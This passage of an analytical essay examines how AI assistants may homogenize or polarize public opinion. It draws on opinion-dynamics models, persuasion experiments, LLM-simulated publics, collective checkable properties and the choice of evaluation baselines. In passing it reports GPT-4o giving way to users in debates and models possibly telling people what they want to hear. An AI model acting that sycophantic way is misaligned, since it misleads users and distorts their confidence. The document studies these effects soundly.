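If the true distance in the second row were 30 points instead of 50, β would be 0.45, and if it were 70, β would be 0.19. Comparing opponents with the average participant can narrow this range. In the model, people who start further from position a move further, and opponents did move more than the average participant. If we assume that opponents started at 25, then 9.4 = s(a − 50) and 15.2 = s(a − 25), which gives s = 0.23 and a of about 90. The replication materials are public, so researchers could replace the assumed starting opinions with real ones.

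Opponents moved more, which also counts against a simple bounded confidence model, in which an assistant has no effect on people far from its position. But participants had agreed to the conversation in advance and were paid for it, whereas someone at home can stop if they dislike what a chatbot says.

The last column of the table is unrealistic because it assumes that everyone debates the same question with a determined persuader at every step. If a step is a week and people have one such conversation a year, the average pull falls from 0.19 to 0.19 / 52, or about 0.004, and the influence share falls from 39% to about 1%. How often people discuss a question with an assistant therefore matters as much as how persuasive the assistant is, but the experiments don't measure frequency. The estimate would fall further if ordinary use has smaller effects, as seems likely, but nobody can yet estimate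 those effects reliably.

### Decay, repetition and other people

Most effects fade quickly. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), a five-minute chat with a bot representing the other political party raised people's warmth towards that party by 9.75 points, but only about a third of this remained a week later. One exception is *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), which found that a chatbot's effect on moral judgments was still present after two weeks, and if anything slightly larger. That experiment had only about 50 participants, and the two-week result barely reached statistical significance.

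The longest follow-up comes from the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, who surveyed participants again 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (margin of error 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to detect.

The Friedkin-Johnsen model can't reproduce both this result and the one-month result. If 39% of an effect survives the first month and the same fraction survives every month after that, less than 0.01% is left after ten months. The experiments found about 15%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different AI models and issues, but those differences can't explain so large a gap. Opinions seem to fall back quickly at first and then keep a small part of the change. A conversation may slightly change the starting opinion x(0) to which people return, which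 the Friedkin-Johnsen model treats as fixed.

If so, repetition matters a great deal. A remainder of 1.9 points is about 4% of a 50-point distance. If every conversation leaves its own remainder, twelve conversations close about 37% of the distance. If later conversations only refresh the first remainder, the total stays near 4%. Hackenburg and colleagues call this an open question. Their participants could return for more sessions, but on a different issue within each study. *Talk2AI* (2026) comes closest to the experiment needed. Each participant discussed one topic, such as climate change, with the same language model (one of four) over four weeks, and the researchers recorded how persuaded they were after each session. Four weeks should be enough to show whether a second or third conversation adds to the effect of the first, but not whether the total lasts for a year.

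The follow-ups also leave out the people participants talk to afterwards. An experiment persuades scattered individuals, whose friends haven't spoken to the assistant and pull them back towards their old views, so some of the measured decay comes from the friends' influence. Suppose a step is a month and 39% of an effect survives it. If people listen only to themselves, λ must be 0.61. If they give half of their social attention to friends whose views haven't changed, λ is only 0.22, because the friends account for the rest of the decay.

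Those two readings imply very different levels of influence when everyone uses the same assistant, because friends have then moved as well and no longer pull anyone back. With s = 0.19 and one conversation a month, the assistant's influence share would be about 24% if λ is 0.61 and about 46% if λ is 0.22. To tell the readings apart, researchers would have to persuade everyone in some groups of friends and only one member of others, then compare how long the effects last.

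## How well opinion models describe real people

The estimates of β in the last section assume the Friedkin-Johnsen model, so they mean little if people don't change their minds in roughly the way it describes. *Computational Agent-based Models in Opinion Dynamics* (Chuang and Rogers, 2023) notes that researchers rarely check the exact formulas of opinion models against data. A few have tested them directly by telling people what others think under controlled conditions and then asking them for their own opinion again.

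### Averaging against careful reasoning

The main alternative to averaging is Bayesian learning, in which a person works out how much independent evidence lies behind each opinion they hear and so gives less weight to opinions that derive from their own.

Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020), in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, designed a game to tell the two apart. They put seven people at a time in a network and gave each a private, unreliable clue to the colour of a hidden bag. Everyone guessed the colour in repeated rounds, with money at stake, and saw their neighbours' guesses after each round. The players were 665 villagers in India and 350 students at ITAM, a university in Mexico City.

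Players could pass on only a guess, not how sure they were, so a DeGroot learner in this game follows the majority of the guesses they see, including their own. This rule can leave a group stuck on a wrong answer. Suppose three friends each see one another and one outsider, and all three guess red. Each counts three reds and at most one blue, so they keep guessing red forever, even if everyone outside the group has worked out that the answer is blue. Bayesian players would sometimes realize that their friends' guesses contain no new evidence and switch to blue.

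| | Indian villagers | Mexican students |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that stayed with a wrong guess when Bayesians would have switched | 94.6% of 74 | 30.3% of 33 |
| Estimated share of Bayesian players | 10% | 50% |
| Standard error of that share, in percentage points | 13 | 18 |

The DeGroot rule won easily among the villagers, where the share of Bayesians is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Neither rule won among the students. In both places about 13% of guesses in the second round broke with both rules, which agree at that stage. (One of the paper's propositions, about when a Bayesian should copy a better-informed neighbour, was too strong. Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2024), in *A Comment on "Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks"*, correct it and say that the experimental results stand.)

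Other experiments also suggest that people differ in how they revise their beliefs. *A Comment on “Learning from Aggregated Opinion”* summarizes three online experiments by Oktar, Lombrozo and Griffiths, in which people revised their beliefs after seeing a summary of others' opinions. A Bayesian model predicted the revisions best overall, but simpler rules fitted a substantial share of the participants better.

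Evidence that people average their opinions doesn't show that averaging makes a crowd more accurate. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, contrasts two findings on whether social influence improves estimates. Lorenz and colleagues (2011) found that it made people's estimates more alike but not more accurate. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found that it can improve a group's estimate if the network is decentralized, meaning nobody has much more influence than anyone else.

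Averaging alone can't produce that improvement, because with balanced weights and equal stubbornness the group's mean ends where it started. The mean can move closer to the truth if the people who are nearly right are also more stubborn. Suppose the true value is 0.5, three people guess 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and each listens equally to all three. If everyone's stubbornness λ is 0.3, the mean stays at 0.7. If the person at 0.5 has λ = 0.6 instead, the mean falls to 0.65. An assistant that everybody consults makes a network highly centralized, so the 2017 result offers no reassurance about it.

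### Predicting real discussions

In *A Theory of the Evolution of Social Power*, Friedkin, Jia and Bullo (2016) tested the Friedkin-Johnsen model on conversations among American undergraduates. Thirty groups of four each discussed 15 dilemmas, such as how confident one should be of success before choosing a risky option with a high payoff over a safer one. Members privately wrote down an opinion from 0 to 100, talked for a median of 11 minutes, and then gave their final opinions.

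Afterwards each member divided 100 units among all four, including themselves, to show how much each person had influenced their opinion. The researchers built W from these units. Someone who kept 40 units and gave 20 to each of the others had a self-weight of 0.4, which the researchers also used as that person's stubbornness. They then calculated the final opinions from the starting opinions, without tuning any numbers to improve the fit.

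The correlation between predicted and actual final opinions was 0.87 across 1,800 opinions. Starting opinions account for some of that, since people who barely move are easy to predict. The correlation between predicted and actual changes is a better test, and it was 0.81. This is the strongest evidence for the Friedkin-Johnsen model in this section.

But members reported their weights after the discussion, when they knew how it had ended. They may have given more weight to people whose opinions were close to their own final ones. So the experiment shows that the model can reconstruct a discussion, but not whether weights measured beforehand could predict the outcome of one.

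The weights also changed from one dilemma to the next. People who had influenced earlier outcomes gave themselves more weight later, and this effect grew over the 15 dilemmas. A W measured on one question may therefore not hold for the next, even in the same group.

### Whether disagreement repels

The models disagree most about distant opinions, which pull hardest under averaging, have no effect under bounded confidence and push people away under repulsion.

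In *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts* (2016), Takács, Flache and Mäs measured how people's opinions change when they see someone else's. In their first study, at the University of Groningen, 89 students rated their opinions on 31 issues from 0 to 100. For several issues, each student then saw one other person's opinion and rated the issue again, which gave 617 exchanges. On the fitted curve, which is almost a straight line, a student 20 points from the other person moved about 2 points towards them, one 50 points away moved about 10, and one 80 points away moved about 17.

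Students who already agreed with the other person moved about 4 points away on average. Takács and colleagues interpret this as a slight wish to be different. The shift may be partly noise, since any change from perfect agreement counts as a move away.

The second study tested whether people move away from the opinions of those they dislike. A hundred students exchanged opinions with real partners. In about half of the 850 exchanges, they could also learn something unflattering about the partner, for example that the partner had betrayed them in a game or sent them a stigmatizing message. Students moved away from the partner's opinion in 8.7% of these exchanges and 7.4% of the others, a difference that chance could easily produce.

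Averaging described people better than bounded confidence or repulsion did. This agrees with the persuasion experiments, where opponents moved furthest. But it was a mild test of repulsion, because the partners were anonymous, the researchers avoided any mention of groups, and the unflattering information lowered the average liking score only from 60 to 57 out of 100. Political enemies may therefore behave differently.

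Two findings from the second study fit averaging models poorly. The models apply the same weight at every step, but after students had seen the partner's opinion once, the next exchange moved them much less. And about 58% didn't move at all the first time. An experiment that reports only the average shift can't show whether a group is staying together or splitting. If ten people at 0.2 hear an opinion of 0.7 and each moves a fifth of the way, all ten end at 0.3. If two of them adopt 0.7 and eight stay put, the mean is again 0.3, but the group has split.

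Models that record only positions also miss changes in certainty. *Person-to-person opinion dynamics* describes an earlier experiment in which pairs of people watched each other's opinions change on a screen and became more confident when they saw their partner give way. An assistant could have the same effect on its users, since GPT-4o gave way to them in the debates that Jiang and colleagues studied.

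### Why the models are hard to fit

Data from outside the laboratory are much worse. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the difficulties: surveys are too infrequent to show how opinions change, experiments are small and artificial, and on social media it is hard to tell who influences whom when news and platform decisions affect everyone at once.

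Survey answers aren't on the models' scale either. On a five-point questionnaire, the smallest possible change is a quarter of the scale, so a move from 0.3 to 0.34 doesn't show up. Unequal spacing between the answers can also make equal influence look unequal. Suppose two people at 0.2 and 0.6 meet halfway, at 0.4, but the questionnaire compresses the lower end of the scale by scoring an opinion x as x². Their scores go from 0.04 and 0.36 to 0.16. The lower person seems to have moved 0.12 and the higher one 0.20, so the lower person looks more persuasive.

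The weights in W are hard to estimate from surveys. For a population of 1,000 people who might all influence one another, W has 999 free weights in each row, or 999,000 in total. Each survey wave (one round of asking everybody) adds only 1,000 equations, so determining the weights would take about a thousand waves. Knowing who talks to whom would greatly reduce the number of unknowns, but surveys seldom record it. Later waves also add less and less information, because people whose opinions have settled give the same answers again.

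When a survey has few waves, different models can fit it equally well. Suppose Hana starts at 0.2 and Ivo at 0.8, and a survey a month later finds them at 0.35 and 0.65. A DeGroot model produces this result if each gives a weight of 0.75 to their own opinion and 0.25 to the other's. A Friedkin-Johnsen model also produces it if each gives a weight of λ = 0.5 to their starting opinion and splits the rest equally between their own current opinion and the other's.

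| Wave | Hana and Ivo in the DeGroot model | Hana and Ivo in the Friedkin-Johnsen model |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.200, 0.800 | 0.200, 0.800 |
| First | 0.350, 0.650 | 0.350, 0.650 |
| Second | 0.425, 0.575 | 0.350, 0.650 |
| Third | 0.463, 0.538 | 0.350, 0.650 |
| End | 0.500, 0.500 | 0.350, 0.650 |

Both models match the first wave exactly but diverge from the second wave on. One ends in complete agreement, while the other keeps half of the original disagreement.

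A second wave doesn't settle the matter, because people don't answer precisely. In the first Groningen study, individual shifts scattered around the fitted curve with a standard deviation of nearly 13 points out of 100. The two models' predictions for the second wave differ by only 7.5 points, so Hana's answer alone can't show which model is right. The average of about 25 people just like her would be enough, but no 25 people in a real population have the same friends and the same weights.

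### Publics made of language models

Because human data are scarce, some researchers simulate the public with language models that play individual people and argue with one another, as Qiu and colleagues did with GPT-4.1-Nano. These simulations can produce as much data as researchers want, but it is unclear whether the data describe real people.

Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, ran the same debate with two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B. The agents debated whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners have replaced every part. In the basic set-up, 50 agents started out strongly agreeing that it is and 50 strongly disagreeing. In each of 100 rounds, every agent debated with a randomly chosen neighbour and could accept the neighbour's argument and move one step closer, reject it and move one step away, or ignore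 it.

The Llama population drifted towards agreeing that it is the same ship, within about 20 rounds when agents often met opponents. When agents met only opponents, this happened even if just 10 of the 100 had agreed at the start. The Gemma population stayed split almost exactly 50–50 for all 100 rounds in every network, unless the researchers told each agent what its neighbours thought and the two sides mixed enough.

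Someone who had used only Llama might have concluded that discussion brings people together, and someone who had used only Gemma that it changes nothing. Each conclusion would be about the model. (The rule that rejection moves an agent away also builds in the repulsion that the Groningen experiments failed to find.)

He et al. fitted the DeGroot and Friedkin-Johnsen models to conversations between language models. Five agents posted messages for 20 rounds about what kind of person a fictional character named Noah is, and a classifier turned each message into a number. In the Friedkin-Johnsen version, the agents could also see their own first message throughout.

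How well the DeGroot equation fit depended heavily on the language model. Its total squared error was 0.009 when all five agents ran on DeepSeek V3 and 1.1 when they ran on Mistral Large. But the prompt told agents to combine the others' messages with their own previous opinions, which is close to an instruction to average, so the good fit partly shows that DeepSeek V3 follows instructions.

The estimated weights weren't stable either. In a group of five different models, DeepSeek V3 gave Qwen2.5 a weight of 0.76 in the DeGroot set-up and zero in the Friedkin-Johnsen set-up. He et al. caution that these results depend on the initial opinions they assigned.

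The agents also seem much easier to influence than people. In single-model groups, He and colleagues' estimates imply an average stubbornness between 0.02 and 0.18, depending on the model. The undergraduates in Friedkin and colleagues' experiment kept about 64 of their 100 units for themselves, a stubbornness of 0.64. The comparison is rough because the tasks and methods differ. Still, for a fixed source with β = 0.05, a gap of that size can change the influence share tenfold, so a limit based on agents like these could be wrong by the same factor.

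Bin Tareaf, who ran 991 simulations of 100-agent societies, agrees with critics that validation is the central unsolved problem in this kind of work. Researchers often judge a simulation by how believable its transcripts are. He also found that giving agents more varied personalities spread their opinions out but made the agents less segregated into camps, so two studies that each reported only one of these measures could reach opposite conclusions.

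Simulated publics can show how a rule might fail before anyone tries it on people, but they are a poor source of values for λ, β or W. Running a simulation thousands of times reduces random error but does not correct for agents that are too easily swayed. A sensible minimum would be to repeat the simulation with several language models and check that the agents reproduce a human result, such as the straight line from Groningen, before using them to predict anything new.

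### What to trust in the short run and the long run

We add an assistant to the two models that fitted Hana and Ivo equally well. Each conversation with it moves a person's opinion 5% of the way to the assistant's position. The table shows how much of the distance to that position the population's average opinion has covered.

| Conversations per person | DeGroot model | Friedkin-Johnsen model, λ = 0.5 |
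|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 7% |
| 10 | 40% | 9% |
| 50 | 92% | 9% |
| No limit | 100% | 9% |

The first two rows are fairly well supported. Across the experiments, people on average moved towards what they heard, and they moved further when they started further away. An averaging rule predicted the size of the change reasonably well over a single discussion. The lower rows depend on stubbornness and on weights that stay the same for months, and the evidence is against constant weights. The Groningen students moved less the second time, the undergraduates' weights shifted from one dilemma to the next, and more of the AI's persuasive effect remained after 5 to 10 months than the Friedkin-Johnsen model allows. Until a study follows the same people and their friends through many conversations, 9% and 92% are both defensible estimates for the fiftieth conversation.

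## Stating homogenization and polarization as checkable properties

Even a perfect forecast of a population's opinions wouldn't show whether an assistant had done harm unless someone had decided which changes count as harm. A collective property records that decision as a specification about the distribution of opinions in a population, rather than about one conversation. Its author has to choose a measure, a threshold, a time horizon and a probability. The choice of measure matters most, because the same changes of opinion can raise one common measure and lower another.

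### Six measures on one population

Suppose ten people form two circles of five friends. Opinions in the lower circle are 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, and opinions in the upper circle are 0.5, 0.7, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.9. Everyone supports their own circle's party except one person at 0.3 and one at 0.7, who support the other circle's party. A year later, everyone in the lower circle is at 0.3 and everyone in the upper circle is at 0.7.

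| Measure | What it is | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average opinion (its change is the mean shift) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Variance | Average squared distance from the mean | 0.080 | 0.040 |
| Party gap | Distance between the two parties' average opinions | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Esteban-Ray index | Size of the blocs and the distance between them | 24 | 66 |
| Disagreement along links | Average distance between two friends' opinions | 0.20 | 0 |
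| Number of groups | Clusters with a gap of more than 0.25 between them | 1 | 2 |

The population has become more alike as measured by the variance and more polarized as measured by the Esteban-Ray index. Both descriptions are right, because the friends in each circle now agree and no one is left in the middle.

The economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray designed their index to be high when a few large blocs stand far apart. Alvim, Amorim and colleagues (2023), in *A Formal Model for Polarization under Confirmation Bias in Social Networks*, calculate it by sorting opinions into five equal bins, from "strongly against" to "strongly in favour". If gᵢ is the fraction of people in bin i and yᵢ is the middle of that bin, the index is the sum, over all ordered pairs of bins, of

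K × gᵢ^(1+α) × gⱼ × |yᵢ − yⱼ|

K only sets the scale, and Alvim and colleagues use 1,000. After the year of discussion, half the people are in each of two bins 0.4 apart, so the index is 1,000 × 2 × 0.5^2.6 × 0.5 × 0.4, or about 66. The index is zero when everyone is in one bin and has a maximum of about 132 when half the population is in each end bin.

The exponent α, between 0 and 2, sets how much extra weight large blocs receive. When α is 0, the index is proportional to the average distance between two randomly chosen people, which fell during the year. The index rises only if α is above about 0.51. Alvim and colleagues use 1.6, as Esteban and Ray suggested, but with α at 0.4, the index of polarization falls for the same ten people.

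The index also depends on where the bin edges fall. The two assistants in the first section change the variance of five people's opinions, but neither changes the five-bin index, because nobody crosses from one bin to another. A person who moves from 0.199 to 0.201 does change it, because that move crosses the edge at 0.2.

The other measures also have limitations. Disagreement along links is zero when everyone agrees, but also when no links connect people who disagree. The number of groups depends on the minimum gap used to separate them. With a minimum of 0.15 instead of 0.25, the ten people would have gone from five groups to two. The party gap fell only because each party's most extreme members moved towards the middle.

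### Two sample properties

Computer scientists write requirements about time in temporal logic, which has symbols for "always" (G) and "eventually" (F). A probabilistic version adds P for the chance that the requirement holds. A variance floor might read: over five years, the variance stays at or above 90% of its baseline in every month, with probability at least 0.95. If Var(t) is the variance in month t and Var₀(t) is the variance in the same month of the baseline world, that becomes

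P≥0.95 [ G≤60 ( Var(t) ≥ 0.9 × Var₀(t) ) ]

In a model where people meet at random, the probability is the fraction of runs in which the variance never drops below the floor.

Putting P after G would weaken the property, because it would require only a 95% chance of passing in each month taken separately. If the months were independent, the chance of passing all 60 would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. Real months aren't independent, since a low variance in May usually means a low variance in June, but the weaker property could still allow a breach in most histories.

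Some breaches might be tolerable if they don't last. Party gaps may widen before an election and shrink afterwards. Let D(t) be the party gap minus its baseline value. A party-gap ceiling with a grace period might say that, over five years, whenever D exceeds 0.05 it returns to 0.05 or less within twelve months, with probability at least 0.9:

P≥0.9 [ G≤60 ( D(t) > 0.05 → F≤12 D(t) ≤ 0.05 ) ]

Checking this takes 72 months of data, because the population has another year to recover from a breach in the last month. The variance floor has no grace period, so a population would fail it if its spread shrank and then recovered, as happened in the first section among people with separate human advisers.

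The threshold also has to be large enough to measure. In a random survey of 1,000 people with the same spread as the ten, the estimated variance has a standard error of about 2.6%, so a 10% fall should be detectable. With 100 people, the standard error is about 8%, and the same fall could easily be due to chance.

### Why a ban on either needs a ban on the other

A variance floor on its own rules out homogenization, and an assistant can satisfy it by driving people apart. The flatterer in the first section raised the variance to 122% of its starting value and would pass easily. A variance ceiling on its own rules out that kind of polarization, and an assistant that brings everyone to the same opinion satisfies it perfectly. A specification that covers both dangers therefore needs a band:

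P≥0.95 [ G≤60 ( 0.9 × Var₀(t) ≤ Var(t) ≤ 1.1 × Var₀(t) ) ]

A single property that requires the floor and ceiling to hold together with probability 0.95 is stricter than two properties that require each to hold with probability 0.95. With separate properties, the floor could fail in 5% of histories and the ceiling in a different 5%, leaving a 90% chance that both hold.

A band on variance still doesn't detect every split. If the two circles had settled at 0.22 and 0.78, the population would have divided into two camps, but its variance would be 0.078, or 98% of its starting value, which is within the band. The Esteban-Ray index would be 66, as before. So the band needs to be combined with a second limit, such as a ceiling on that index or on the number of groups.

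A percentage band is also most restrictive for the populations that most need to change. In a country divided evenly between 0.1 and 0.9, the variance is 0.16, and a 90% floor lets each side move towards the other by only about 0.02. In a group of 100 people with 99 at 0.3 and one at 0.5, a second dissenter moving to 0.5 roughly doubles the variance, which breaches a 110% ceiling. Measuring against a baseline helps only if the baseline itself changes, so an assistant that helps to reconcile two camps can still breach the floor.

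### Agreement on a fact

The variance of people's opinions falls whether they learn the same fact or are led to the same mistake, so it can't distinguish the two. Suppose five people initially rate a vaccine's safety at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the best evidence supports 0.9. The table compares assistants that each move all five people a fifth of the way towards one position, which differs between assistants.

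| Position of the assistant | Mean | Variance | Average squared distance from 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.50 | 0.080 | 0.240 |
| 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.051 | 0.154 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.051 | 0.211 |
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.051 | 0.282 |

All three assistants break the variance floor by the same amount, including the one that is right, but the errors in the last column differ. This error equals the variance plus the squared distance between the mean and the truth, so it can fall because people's opinions converge or because their mean moves closer to the truth. For a factual question, a ceiling on this error is a better property than a band on the variance.

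Someone then has to separate questions that have a factual answer, such as whether vaccines are safe, from those that also involve values, such as whether vaccination should be compulsory. One possible test comes from *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. In it, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Claude to try to represent multiple perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus". A specification could apply the band to those questions and the error measure to the rest. But deciding where a consensus exists is contentious, and a developer that decides this helps set the standard by which it is judged.

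The centre of the band is just as contentious, because the current spread of opinion isn't neutral. Gallup's polls put American approval of marriage between Black and white people at 4% in 1958 and 94% in 2021. If approval counts as 1 and disapproval as 0, the variance was 0.038 in 1958, reached 0.25 when the country was evenly split, and was 0.056 in 2021. Under a ceiling fixed at 110% of the 1958 variance, the whole change would have counted as polarization. A baseline that moves with the rest of society avoids this, but a band around it would still have limited how much an assistant could contribute to the change.

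No one is obviously suited to set the band. Developers have a commercial interest in loose limits. Governments have an interest in winning elections, and a ceiling on polarization would give them a pretext for making assistants discourage opposition. A panel of citizens would be more legitimate, but its members would need to understand what a variance of 0.07 means for their country.

### Organised deliberation as a standard

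Another approach is to agree on a fair way of changing minds and then check whether an assistant changes them similarly. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses the deliberative poll, which James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers poll a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then poll them again. People who disagree about the right answer may still accept this as a fair way to reach one.

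The benchmark draws on four American polls from 2019 to 2023 covering 65 policy proposals, from ranked-choice voting to nuclear power, grouped into twelve topics. (The counts Hewitt and colleagues list by topic add up to 63.) Half of the topics concern how chatbots should behave. The researchers then recruited 4,088 Americans online and randomly assigned each to a topic and to one of six widely used models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters of participants discussed their topic with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel. Nobody told the models to persuade, so the experiment is closer to ordinary use than most of the experiments in the earlier section on persuasion.

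Conversations lasted ten minutes on average. Proposals that gained support after deliberation also tended to gain support after conversations with a model, on both the political topics (p = 0.02) and the chatbot topics (p = 0.01). This pattern did not appear in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues interpret the match as early evidence that the models' influence is broadly beneficial.

The spread of opinion, measured as the standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 10, rose by 0.11 on political topics and 0.10 on chatbot topics after conversations with a model, whereas deliberation had lowered it by 0.13. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 after deliberation but hardly changed after the conversations (+0.03, p = 0.71). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but they didn't test this. The evidence that the models widened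 the spread is also weak, because the difference in spread from the travel group wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.07).

If we assume the standard deviation started at 3 points, a rise of 0.11 increases the variance by about 7%, and a fall of 0.13 reduces it by about 8%. Either change fits within a 10% band, but a second equal change in the same direction would exceed it. An assistant that reproduced the effects of deliberation, including the narrowing of opinion, could therefore push the variance below the band's lower limit after two rounds. Anyone who wants an assistant both to match deliberation and to stay within the band has to decide which standard takes priority when they conflict.

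The six models also had similar effects. Only one of the twelve topics showed a significant difference between them, and it was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. If the models do push in the same direction, competition between developers won't offset their influence the way human advisers with different views offset one another. But the experiment assigned only about 43 people to discuss each topic with each model, so it could have missed moderate differences.

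Hewitt and colleagues list several limits. Experts choose the briefing materials, so the polls can't be free of bias. All the data are American, and polls go out of date, which is why the benchmark leaves out immigration. A model might change minds for better reasons than a poll did, and the benchmark would score this as a fault. They don't want developers to use it as a training target, partly because a match in direction doesn't show that people changed their minds in the same way. A developer who trained on it could produce a model that argues for whatever the poll participants came to favour.

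The benchmark also covers only one conversation per person, with no discussion among participants afterwards. It could still supply a checkable property, such as a minimum correlation with the polls across a fixed list of proposals. But that property concerns average shifts, and this experiment shows that a model can do well on those without narrowing the gap between parties the way deliberation did.

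### What current rules leave unmeasured

Anthropic's constitution comes closest to describing the problem. Askell and colleagues write that, because so many people send Claude messages, its decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices". They recommend imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message and choosing the best reply for all of them. They also want Claude to be mindful of its influence on society and to favour approaches that avoid "excessive dependence on AI or a homogenization of views". In a section on preserving epistemic autonomy, meaning people's ability to reason for themselves, they also warn about manipulation and complacency.

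These passages contain no measure, threshold or time horizon, and homogenization isn't among the constitution's hard constraints, the acts that Claude must never commit. The exercise with 1,000 users is about the harm that some of them might do with the answer. Applying it to opinions would mean looking at the opinions that all 1,000 hold after reading the answer. Even a perfectly balanced answer may draw them all towards 0.5, so even-handedness doesn't prevent homogenization.

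Claude can't check for homogenization or polarization from inside a conversation, where it sees only one user. Anthropic is better placed to do so because, according to the constitution, it can see patterns across many interactions that single conversations may not reveal. Anthropic's own tests are therefore the natural place to check these collective properties. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany raises the related difficulty that the constitution doesn't settle what happens when loyalty to Anthropic conflicts with building an epistemic ecosystem of trust.

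OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The version introduced in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) has a rule against steering users in pursuit of an agenda. The October 2026 version rests on five values, including human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model undermines human agency if it privately decides "what future society should choose".

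A rule against agendas doesn't cover an assistant that shifts opinions without having one. The post-editing models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested shifted opinions in one direction despite instructions to keep the writer's meaning. A model that adjusted its answers to keep the variance of opinions within a band would be making the kind of decision about society's future that the passage warns against. The developer would therefore have to enforce the band, by measuring effects between releases and publicly changing the model's defaults.

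OpenAI tests whether its models follow the Model Spec, using prompts that cover all the parts about text conversations. OpenAI calls the result a "low-resolution" view because the set of prompts is small. Even a much larger set would have the limitation described in the first section, because each test evaluates replies, not a population.

Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act does cover effects on populations. It applies to platforms and search engines with an average of at least 45 million monthly users. Tsirtsis and colleagues explain that these companies must investigate and mitigate systemic risks, including negative effects on civic discourse and elections. Other articles require independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. A standalone assistant falls under these rules only if regulators class it as a platform or a search engine.

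Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that judges would count biased editing as a systemic risk, because biased text needn't be illegal or false and nobody has shown that it damages civic discourse or changes votes. They find a similar gap in the EU's AI Act, which classes a system as high-risk if its intended purpose is to influence votes. An unintentionally biased assistant has no such purpose, no matter how many people it influences. They also question whether the EU would enforce its rules against large American companies.

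Judges would want an estimate of the equilibrium shift as evidence. Article 34, as Tsirtsis and colleagues summarize it, lists kinds of harm without saying how to measure them or how large an effect must be to count. A platform could therefore report finding no negative effect on civic discourse without saying what it compared.

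## Choosing the baseline against which an assistant's effect is measured

A company can turn a failed test into a pass by changing the baseline against which evaluators measure its assistant's effect. This counterfactual baseline is an imagined world without the assistant, or with a substitute in its place. The variance floor in the last section depends on such a baseline, because Var₀(t) is the variance in that imagined world.

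Suppose average support for a proposal is 56 out of 100, and a specification allows an assistant to shift support by at most 3 points. These figures and the others in the table are invented.

| Baseline | Average support in that world | Effect of the assistant | Result under the 3-point limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions before release | 50 | +6 | Fails |
| No AI at all | 52 | +4 | Fails |
| The search engine people used before | 54 | +2 | Passes |
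| A rival assistant with the same lean | 56 | 0 | Passes |
| The same assistant with neutral answers | 51.8 | +4.2 | Fails |

Of the baselines considered here, only opinions before release can be taken from an old survey. But comparing current opinions with them attributes every later change to the assistant, including the 2 points that support would have gained anyway. The comparison can also hide an effect. If a scandal had lowered support by 4 points while the assistant raised it by 4, support would match the old survey and the assistant would appear to have had no effect.

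A baseline of "no AI at all" is incomplete unless it specifies what people would do instead. They might ask a friend, and it isn't clear how far assistants have replaced such conversations. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compares communities whose questions a model could answer with control communities. Monthly posts in the first group rose by 5.1% relative to the controls. That rise could be chance, but the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. Earlier studies had found falls of 8% in Reddit advice communities and 25% on the programming site Stack Overflow.

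If people would otherwise have heard from a persuasive human, the assistant's extra effect may be close to zero. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports an experiment in which chatbots moved an index of support for immigration by 0.363 relative to a placebo. Human persuaders moved it by 0.349, and the difference was not significant.

*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a large field experiment that used a search engine as the baseline. The experiment covered 37,561 readers who searched the Washington Post's website in late 2024. Some saw ordinary search results, and others saw an AI answer above the same results. Readers with AI answers consumed 69% more information on the most widely read topics, so they had more in common. Yet their reading was more varied, with the effective number of topics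 per reader rising from 4.58 to 5.55.

Both results depend on counting an AI answer as consumed once it appears on the screen. If we count only the articles that readers opened, the widely read topics reached 35.1% of readers with AI answers and 36.9% of those without. The experiment covered a single newspaper's archive, and it measured topics rather than opinions, so it can't show whether readers who saw the same answer came to agree.

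Using a rival assistant as the baseline usually understates an assistant's effect, because assistants tend to lean the same way. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from different companies expressed similar opinions and introduced similar biases when they edited posts, possibly because their training data overlap.

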